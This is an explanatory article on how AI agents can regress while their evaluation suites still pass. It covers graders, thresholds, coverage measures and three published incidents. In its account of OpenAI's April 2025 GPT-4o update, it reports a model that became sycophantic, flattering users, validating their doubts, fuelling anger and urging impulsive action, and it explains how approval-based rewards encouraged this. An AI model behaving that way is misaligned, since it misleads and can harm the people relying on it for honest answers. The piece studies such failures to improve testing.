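# Why AI agents can get worse while their evaluation suites still pass

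## What an evaluation suite tests and how it can miss a regression

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database query or a payment function, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gives up. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search documents. They change these agents constantly, and any change can make an agent worse at something it used to do well, which software engineers call a regression. To catch regressions before users do, teams run each new version on an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks with a check on the result of each. If enough tasks pass to meet the suite's threshold, the suite is called green and the team releases the version; otherwise it is called red.

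An agent can get worse while its evaluation suite still passes, as happened with Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model is only one part of an agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on regression testing, defines an agent as the combination of its prompt (the standing instructions), its tools, its language model with version and sampling settings, and the logic that controls each step. The software that runs this logic is usually called the harness. It gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and manages the session. A deployed product also depends on servers and caches, so "agent system" here means all of these together.

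Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check a customer's identity and issue refunds. Several things can change how it behaves. The shop can switch to a newer model. Someone can shorten the prompt and lose a sentence about sale items, or rename a field in the refund tool. An engineer can save money by lowering the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A cache can keep serving last month's refund policy. The model's provider can also move traffic to different servers, even if nobody at the shop has changed anything.

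*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite that runs automatically when the model, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or document collection changes. Neither recommendation helps much when a provider changes something without telling its customers, because the customers don't know they need to run the suite.

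Model upgrades do change behaviour in ways a user would notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude models, one version wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python and another wrapped its output in metadata. The paper has weaker evidence that behaviour changes without an announced upgrade. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test for safe encoding the next day, which the paper takes as a sign of a change in infrastructure. That may be right, but one function tested on two days can't rule out ordinary variation. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying agent failures, notes that a model's output is not exactly reproducible even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice.

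The harness and the checks can affect an agent's score as much as the model does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. The same model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed faulty grading and unclear tasks and used a less restrictive harness. The guide does not separate the effect of the fixes from that of the new harness. If a team tests with one harness and ships another, its results describe a different product from the one its users get.

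### Tasks, trials, graders and thresholds

In the vocabulary of Anthropic's guide, a task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success. For the refund agent, a task might be an annoyed customer asking for her money back for a $60 kettle. One run of the agent on that task is a trial. The agent may succeed in one trial and fail in the next, so teams run several. The transcript records everything that happened during the trial, while the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. The transcript can show the agent telling the customer that her refund is on its way even though the payments database holds no refund.

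A grader checks whether an aspect of the trial was acceptable. In the guide's version of the refund task, one grader checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A second language model judges empathy and clarity against a written rubric, and a rule caps the conversation at ten turns. The team then has to combine these results into one verdict, either by requiring the trial to pass every grader or by adding up weighted scores and accepting any total above a threshold.

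The pass rate is the share of trials that pass, and the release threshold is the lowest pass rate at which the team will ship. If the shop runs each of its 40 tasks three times and sets the threshold at 95%, it ships any version that passes at least 114 of the 120 trials.

Whether 95% is a sensible threshold depends on what the suite is for. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what an agent can do and should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression evaluations, which check that the agent still handles what it used to and should stay near 100%. A score of 60% is unremarkable on a capability suite but means that something broke on a regression suite. Once an agent has mastered a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression suite to check that the agent can still do it reliably.

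This is a sensible way to build a suite, but it tends to leave out behaviour that has always worked and that nobody thought to write down. People add tasks because they found them hard, received a complaint about them, or already checked them by hand.

### Four conditions for a red result

Bhardwaj defines a regression as a drop in the true pass rate, from the old version to the new one, of more than some margin. That definition is workable for a release gate, but it counts only losses that the existing tasks and graders can detect. Here it is more useful to define a regression as a change that makes the system worse on a property that matters, whether or not any test shows it. Four things have to happen for such a regression to make a suite fail.

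1. At least one task exercises the changed behaviour, so that the agent acts differently in a trial.
2. A grader detects the difference.
3. The metric counts the difference as a loss.
4. The loss stands out from run-to-run noise and takes the result below the threshold.

The lost sentence about sale items told the agent to refund them in store credit, and without it the agent pays cash. If none of the 40 tasks involves a sale item, the trials go as before and the suite still passes. If one does, a $60 cash refund still satisfies the graders described above, which check for a processed refund of $100 or less. An added grader for the payment method would fail the trial, but under weighted scoring, a polite, clear and quick conversation may still raise the total above the passing score. If the team requires every grader to pass, the task fails in all three trials, but the pass rate drops only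 from 100% to 97.5%. That is above the 95% threshold, so the shop ships the new version and starts paying out cash it doesn't owe.

The way a suite scores repeated trials can also hide a regression. Some teams count a task as passed if at least one of *k* trials succeeds (pass@k), while others require all *k* to succeed (pass^k). If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 95% to 75% per trial, the chance of at least one success in three trials falls only from 99.99% to 98.4%, which would be easy to miss. The chance that all three succeed falls from 86% to 42%. Anthropic's guide recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time.

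Sometimes only one check in a suite catches a regression. Course material from Anthropic describes an invented case at an insurer, where a coding agent's instruction file includes a line against logging the full contents of requests and responses, since these can hold personal data. An engineer deletes the line to shorten the file, and it looks redundant because other safeguards already keep data fields tagged as personal out of the logs. Asked to add some logging, the agent now logs the whole response, including an untagged free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The code's own tests pass, and so does the insurer's privacy script, which checks only for tagged fields. Of five checks on the task, one fails because someone had written it to test for exactly what the deleted line forbade, and without it the suite would have passed.

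### The older account in software testing

Software testers worked out most of this chain decades before language models. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, a paper by Voas and Miller from the early 1990s, lists three conditions for a fault to cause a failure: an input must execute the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong internal state, and that state must carry through to the output. Voas and Miller were arguing against the assumption that running more of the code is enough to find its faults. Later work named the steps reachability, infection and propagation, and Li and Offutt added revealability, which requires the test to check the part of the result that is wrong.

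*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example of a fault that a test triggers but doesn't detect. A program charges a month's subscription to a wallet holding 10 units and marks the customer as an active member. The planted fault changes one "less than" to "less than or equal to", so that a wallet at exactly zero cancels the membership. The test executes the faulty line, the membership changes to inactive, and the wrong value remains until the end of the test. But the test checks only that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty, so it passes even though the customer has paid for a membership that was cancelled.

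They then measured how often each step occurs, using 43,577 planted faults in ten open-source Java projects and more than 1.1 million test runs. Depending on the project, 64.3% to 94.1% of the runs that executed a fault had a wrong internal state. The error lasted to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of those runs. In nine projects, 60.3% to 95.2% of the runs with a surviving error failed; in the tenth, jline-reader, only about 29% did. Overall, 22.0% to 67.2% of the runs that executed a fault failed.

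These figures do not carry over to agents directly. They leave out runs that never reached the fault. They also describe single test runs, but several tests usually reach the same fault (between 8 and 104 on average, depending on the project), so one test may catch what another misses. An agent suite of 20 to 50 tasks, the size Anthropic suggests as a start, can rarely provide that redundancy. Faults in ordinary programs also often cause crashes, which fail a test even if nobody wrote a check for the error. In the commons-cli project, 30% of the failing runs that Du and colleagues examined for this involved an abnormal exit from the faulty code. An agent that misapplies a refund policy writes a friendly message instead of crashing, so the test fails only if it checks for the error.

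The older account also divides the first condition for agents into finer parts. A trial can reach the gap in the prompt without causing an error, as when a task involves a sale item but the agent offers store credit anyway because the order record happens to mention it. An error can also occur without reaching the outcome, as when the agent starts a cash refund but corrects itself after the payment tool returns a warning. Revealability depends on whether the grader detects an error that does reach the outcome.

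Testing agents adds the conditions about metric and threshold. In a conventional suite, one failed test is enough to indicate a regression. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing regression tests for systems built on language models, cites Ma and colleagues' argument that one failure is no longer enough when outputs vary from run to run, and that an average over all the tests is too coarse a replacement. Some aggregation is unavoidable, and it can hide a regression.

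### The arithmetic of detection

Write E for "a task exercises the changed behaviour", G for "a grader detects the difference", M for "the metric counts it as a loss" and T for "the loss exceeds noise and crosses the threshold". For a regression drawn at random from those a team might ship, the chance of a red result is

P(red) = P(E) × P(G | E) × P(M | E, G) × P(T | E, G, M),

where the bar means "given that". If each factor is 80%, the product is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Four links that each sound respectable catch about 41% of regressions and let 59% through. To catch 90% with four equal links, each would have to work 97.4% of the time. The 80% is an illustration; nobody has measured these four rates for a real agent suite in the work discussed here.

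Because the probabilities are multiplied, the weakest link limits detection the most. With three links at 80% and one at 20%, detection is about 10%. Perfecting the three good links would only double it, to 20%, while raising the weak one to 80% would quadruple it. In *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*, Voas instead took a weighted average of his estimates for execution, infection and propagation to rank parts of a program by how easily they might hide faults. This average can guide where to test harder, but it is not a probability of detection. Code that no test executes could still score two thirds on an equally weighted average, even though the tests have no chance of revealing a fault in it.

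Each factor also has to be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose a team measures each of the four links separately and finds 80% every time, but half of its regressions are easy ones that pass every link and the other half are hard ones that pass each link with probability 60%. The suite then catches 56% overall, more than the 41% found by multiplying the four rates, but only 13% of the hard half. This pattern seems likely, since a team that never thought of a behaviour will have written neither a task nor a grader for it. Rerunning the suite the next night reduces noise but does little to catch the regressions it missed, because the tasks and graders are the same.

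### What a green result licenses

The *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, in its chapter *Software Testing*, describes testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain. A passing result therefore shows only that a particular configuration, when the team ran it, passed enough of the suite's tasks under its graders to meet the threshold. How strongly that result supports the conclusion that the agent has not got worse depends on how likely the suite was to fail if the agent had got worse.

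Voas made the same point about conventional programs, arguing that a lack of failures is weaker evidence of correctness when faults can easily stay hidden. Suppose one new version in ten contains a regression, and the suite never fails a good version. A green result then lowers the chance that the version is worse from 10% to about 6% if the suite catches 41% of regressions, or to about 1% if it catches 90%, but the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

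Anthropic warns that automated evaluations can create "false confidence" when they don't match real usage, and recommends combining them with production monitoring, user feedback and reading transcripts. Combining methods helps because a suite detects a regression only if every step in detection succeeds, and another method may catch what the suite misses. Two methods that each find 41% of regressions would together find 65% if their misses were independent. However, monitoring and user feedback find a regression only after it has reached users.

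## Three documented cases in which quality fell while evaluations passed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes in which a product got worse after passing their checks. The episodes involved a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, server bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and a series of changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. Together the accounts describe seven changes. Anthropic's tests showed that one of them reduced quality, but the company shipped it anyway because it thought the gain in speed was worth it. The tests missed the problems with the other six, which were revealed mostly by user complaints.

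### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model tried to please users at the expense of honest answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT was closer to a chatbot than to the refund agent described above, but OpenAI decided on new versions in much the same way, by running tests and looking at the scores.

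In the training OpenAI used for the update, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and highly scored responses become more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Only tests of the combined model could have detected that effect.

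OpenAI ran several kinds of evaluation. Offline evaluations scored the model's responses to fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. In-house experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small group of real users and compared them with users of the old one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

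The offline results were generally good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had produced a pre-deployment evaluation. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease. The A/B test was misleading because people often like being agreed with, so their approval can rise as a model becomes less honest.

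Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI releases, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. In hindsight it clearly was a mistake, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

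OpenAI then watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could easily tell which release was to blame because it had just made one large change and anyone could see the effect in an ordinary conversation.

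Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew before the release. The company says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times investigated, interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's summary of that investigation, the new version, known internally as HH, won its A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone called it sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* also reports that the team was overruled because of the A/B results. If the newspaper is right, the decision-makers had a specific warning, and more of the blame falls on them and less on the tests.

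The same investigation found signs of trouble before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that in March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. Comparing a new version with an old one can't reveal a fault that both share.

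OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to train the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty, let more users test versions before release and broaden its evaluations. The longer report went further:

- OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
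- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations.

At least the first promise led to published numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations and its successor, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. Its preliminary measurements on real traffic are better evidence. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In October the company added an evaluation set for emotional reliance, which it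 describes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

Claude got worse in August 2025 because of faults in the systems that served it, whereas GPT-4o had got worse because OpenAI retrained it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

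One was a routing error. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Those requests got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The share was at most 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

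Users noticed more than these percentages might suggest. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of this happening at least once. This estimate is rough because the rate rose later and the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. Some people therefore had problems for a whole conversation while others saw nothing unusual.

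Another bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. The configuration sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very rare. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

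A workaround for an earlier fault had hidden the remaining bug. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likeliest. In December 2024 Anthropic found that on TPUs the likeliest token was sometimes left out, and its engineers added a workaround. They later traced the fault to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and could give different tokens the highest probability. In late August 2025 they deployed a fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when an engineer switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects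 that it also affected some users of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It doesn't report what share of requests this bug or the output corruption affected.

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers spot-check it, and deploys it to a small "canary" group. The company admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might put a stray Thai character in a line of code, get a syntax error when it runs the code, correct the line and pass the task. The user would lose time and pay for extra tokens, but a grader that checks only the finished code would not detect the mistake.

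Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The refund shop's suite of 120 trials illustrates the difficulty. If 0.8% of trials go to a bad server, there is a 38% chance that none of the 120 does. On average about one will, and if it fails, the pass rate drops by less than one percentage point. At the 16% peak, about 19 trials would go to a bad server, and if the agent recovered in two thirds of them, the pass rate would fall by about five points, enough to make the suite fail. But the suite would detect the problem only if it ran on the servers that users reach, while they were failing. Anthropic's promise to run evaluations continuously on its production systems suggests that it had not been doing so.

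Finding the causes took weeks. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's load-balancing change. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can view conversations that users have not reported. The company rolled back the change that corrupted output on 2 September and began deploying the routing fix on 4 September. It reversed the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

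Anthropic promised evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, continuous evaluation in production, and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests and thought the remedies relied too much on evaluations. He has a point, since a direct test of the token-selection code doesn't depend on whether Claude recovers from its errors. However, such a test would still have needed the right batch size and configuration, and the exact method removes the need to find them.

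### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces about six weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were not affected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users in a comment posted as bcherny. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, and they could switch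 back.

Many users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, which could mean they were content with it or rarely changed settings. After more complaints, the company restored the high default on 7 April and called the earlier change the wrong tradeoff. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists this among the problems Anthropic's evaluations failed to catch, but by Anthropic's own account the tests showed a loss, and the company accepted it, misjudging how much users would mind.

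By contrast, no one caught the cache bug before it shipped. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed conversations, which reduces the computation needed for the next message, and deletes them after a period of inactivity. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to reduce processing when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Since the cached copy would be gone by then, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once and send a shorter conversation.

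Because of a bug, it kept dropping old reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused some people to reach their usage limits sooner than expected, because the shortened requests kept missing the cache.

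The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. To trigger the bug, a tester had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it, which few automated tests are likely to do. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

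The last change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Claude Opus 4.7, which it was about to release, tended to write a lot. The company tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

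That result is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic does not say how many evaluations the broader set contained, how much their scores vary from run to run, or whether 3% means percentage points. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Scores dropped on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one line of a prompt is easy, so the decision was reasonable even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

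Users had been describing the symptoms for weeks. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that developers saw Claude ignore instructions, take inappropriate shortcuts and make more mistakes in complex work. The best-known complaint appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to InfoQ, she had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but now tended to edit first. Cherny replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users without reducing it.

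InfoQ considers her findings a close match for the three causes, but she dates the shift to between late February and early March, partly before the first of the three changes. A complaint from a research manager at Microsoft fits better. He told his followers that Claude had been sloppy for two weeks even though he had set the effort to maximum. The lower default can't explain that, but the cache bug could. Nobody has published a check of his sessions.

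Outside measurements of code quality are also inconclusive. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Neither figure isolates the effect of a change to Claude Code.

Nolan also writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency and says it had been investigating complaints since early March, but that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Passing evaluations can also do harm by giving a company a reason to doubt users' complaints.

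Anthropic announced these remedies:

- More of its staff would use exactly the public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers would keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- New tools would make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model would apply only to that model.
- Any change that might cost intelligence would get a broader evaluation suite, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.
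- Its automated code reviewer would see more of the surrounding code. Given the necessary repositories, a reviewer running on Opus 4.7 found the cache bug afterwards, while one running on Opus 4.6 did not.

The company also reset its subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt after the company announced their removal. The user had written a script to counter the instructions and several other suspected causes of careless work. InfoQ takes the better output that followed as confirmation that the length limit had hurt quality, but the script's other corrections could also explain the improvement.

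### What these accounts cannot show

These cases do not show how often evaluation suites catch regressions. When a suite catches one before a release, the team fixes it and has no reason to publish anything. A company writes a public report when the suite has missed a problem and enough users have complained. Suppose a company makes 100 harmful changes in a year. Three problems would become public if its suite caught 97 and users noticed the other three, but also if the suite caught only 7 and users noticed three of the remaining 93. Readers of the reports could not tell from them how well the suite worked.

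Complaints are also an imperfect signal. In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team investigated and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, repeated summarising of long conversations reduced accuracy, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ran evaluations on successive versions of the program and found no drop. People were using Codex with more complicated setups than before, which may account for some of the complaints.

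In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes a bug that OpenAI's investigation missed. By his account, it shipped in Codex on 1 October 2025, was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October, and came to light when he reported it with benchmarks in January 2026. His account does not establish how many of the earlier complaints the bug explains.

The companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch differs from what its employees told the New York Times. Anthropic has denied reducing quality to save computing power, and outsiders cannot check its list of causes against its internal records.

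Independent evidence is scarce. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but did not solve significantly more tasks. Changes to context management, the part of the harness where Anthropic's cache bug arose, were among those most often associated with lower quality.

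Ben Sghaier and colleagues add that every version in which they documented a drop in quality had passed all of the project's automated checks. This is to be expected, because they studied released versions, and a project tends to release only what passes its checks. The checks were also mostly conventional ones, which test the program's code and not how well the agent does its work. The researchers suspect that running a full benchmark on every change would cost too much. Their finding therefore shows what happens without a good evaluation suite, but it is weak evidence of how often a good one fails.

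### Which condition failed

The table matches each change to the four conditions for a red result, labelled exercise, grader, metric, and noise or threshold. The companies did not use this scheme, so the assignments are inferences from their descriptions, and several changes could plausibly fit more than one label. Errors that Claude recovered from are listed under exercise because they did not affect the outcome.

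| Change | When users had it | Condition that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Grader: no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. Metric: the A/B test rewarded answers that users liked. |
| Routing error | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Exercise: evaluations did not run continuously on production servers, and Claude often recovered. Noise: at first the error affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. |
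| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Grader: Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters only afterwards. Noise: the errors were occasional. |
| Token-selection bug | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Exercise: the bug needed particular batch sizes and configurations. Noise: the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. |
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Threshold: tests showed a loss, and Anthropic accepted it in return for speed. |
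| Cache bug | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Exercise: the bug appeared only after an idle hour, and an unrelated change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Exercise or grader: the original evaluations showed no drop and a broader set did. Noise may also have hidden a loss of 3%. |

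## Behaviour that no test exercises

Several of the changes described above probably went undetected partly because no task exercised the behaviour that had changed. Software engineers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, the share of some defined set, such as the lines of a program, that a test suite reaches. Coverage depends on what the team decides to count, and it doesn't show whether the tests would detect a fault.

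### Coverage of ordinary code

For ordinary code, engineers usually measure test coverage by counting the statements, branches or paths that the tests run. Suppose the online shop has a function that calculates a refund. It starts with the price, subtracts the value of a voucher if the customer used one, and then subtracts a 10% restocking fee if the customer opened the box. One test with a voucher and an opened box runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because neither condition was false in the test.

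The shop could replace this test with two others, one with a voucher only and one with an opened box only. Statement and branch coverage would then both be 100%. Path coverage, the share of possible routes through the function that the tests take, would be 50%, because neither test combines a voucher with an opened box, and neither omits both. If the function wrongly calculated the fee from the full price instead of the amount the customer paid, it would refund $44 instead of $45 for an opened $60 kettle bought with a $10 voucher. The two tests would miss this error because it occurs only when both conditions hold.

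Path coverage would have shown the gap, but it quickly becomes impractical. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 paths, and a loop without a fixed limit gives infinitely many.

### Why code coverage transfers poorly to agents

An agent's harness can be a short loop of code, and one ordinary refund may run nearly every statement in it. But the shop's refund policy is in the prompt, which the model receives in full in every trial. If no customer in the suite asks about a sale item, a coverage tool won't report the gap, because the missing test leaves no line of code unexecuted.

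Bhardwaj similarly argues that code coverage assumes a deterministic program whose possible paths follow from its source code. An agent given the same task may reach a behaviour in one trial and not in another. If a task leads the agent to consult the policy on sale items in 30% of trials, there is a 66% chance that it will do so at least once in three trials. The suite may therefore reach that behaviour in one run and miss it in the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

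An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. An order lookup can return a full-price item, a sale item, two similar orders or an error message. The harness may run the same code in all four cases while the agent responds differently to each.

The history of the session can also change what the agent does. An agent may reliably check a customer's identity at the start of a conversation but skip the check after forty messages. Claude Code's cache bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. A conventional coverage tool marks a line as covered once the line has run, regardless of what happened earlier in the session.

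### A five-part measure for agents

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, a single-author technical report, proposes a coverage measure with five parts, each between 0 and 100%. The report also presents Bhardwaj's own software for calculating the measure. The table applies the formulas to the refund agent, using invented figures.

| Part | Formula | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
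| Decision paths | Distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states reached and λ the number expected for this type of agent | s = 9, λ = 50: 16% |
| Boundaries | Limits of tool parameters tested ÷ all such limits | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Models | Models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a trial, such as looking up the order, checking the customer's identity and issuing the refund. Nobody can list every possible path of an open-ended agent, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with the Chao1 formula from ecology. If the trials contain *d* distinct paths, of which f₁ appear once and f₂ appear twice, the estimate is *d* + f₁²/(2f₂). Having many paths that appear only once suggests that others remain unseen. With 12 paths, four seen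 once and two seen twice, the estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16.

This estimate is likely to make a narrow suite look more complete than it is. The formula estimates how many paths the existing tasks would produce if the team ran them many more times. It can't account for paths that only a missing task would produce, just as samples from one pond can't show how many species live in the next. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that coverage can fall when testing finds a new path. If one more trial of the refund agent takes one, the number of known paths rises to 13, but the estimated total rises to 19.25, so coverage drops from 75% to 68%.

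A state consists of the agent's place in its workflow, its stored variables and a record of the recent conversation. Conversations can vary without limit, so the team first has to group states into a finite number of types. If the team doesn't record how long a session has been idle, a session resumed after two hours looks the same as a fresh one, and the score can't show that the resumed session is untested.

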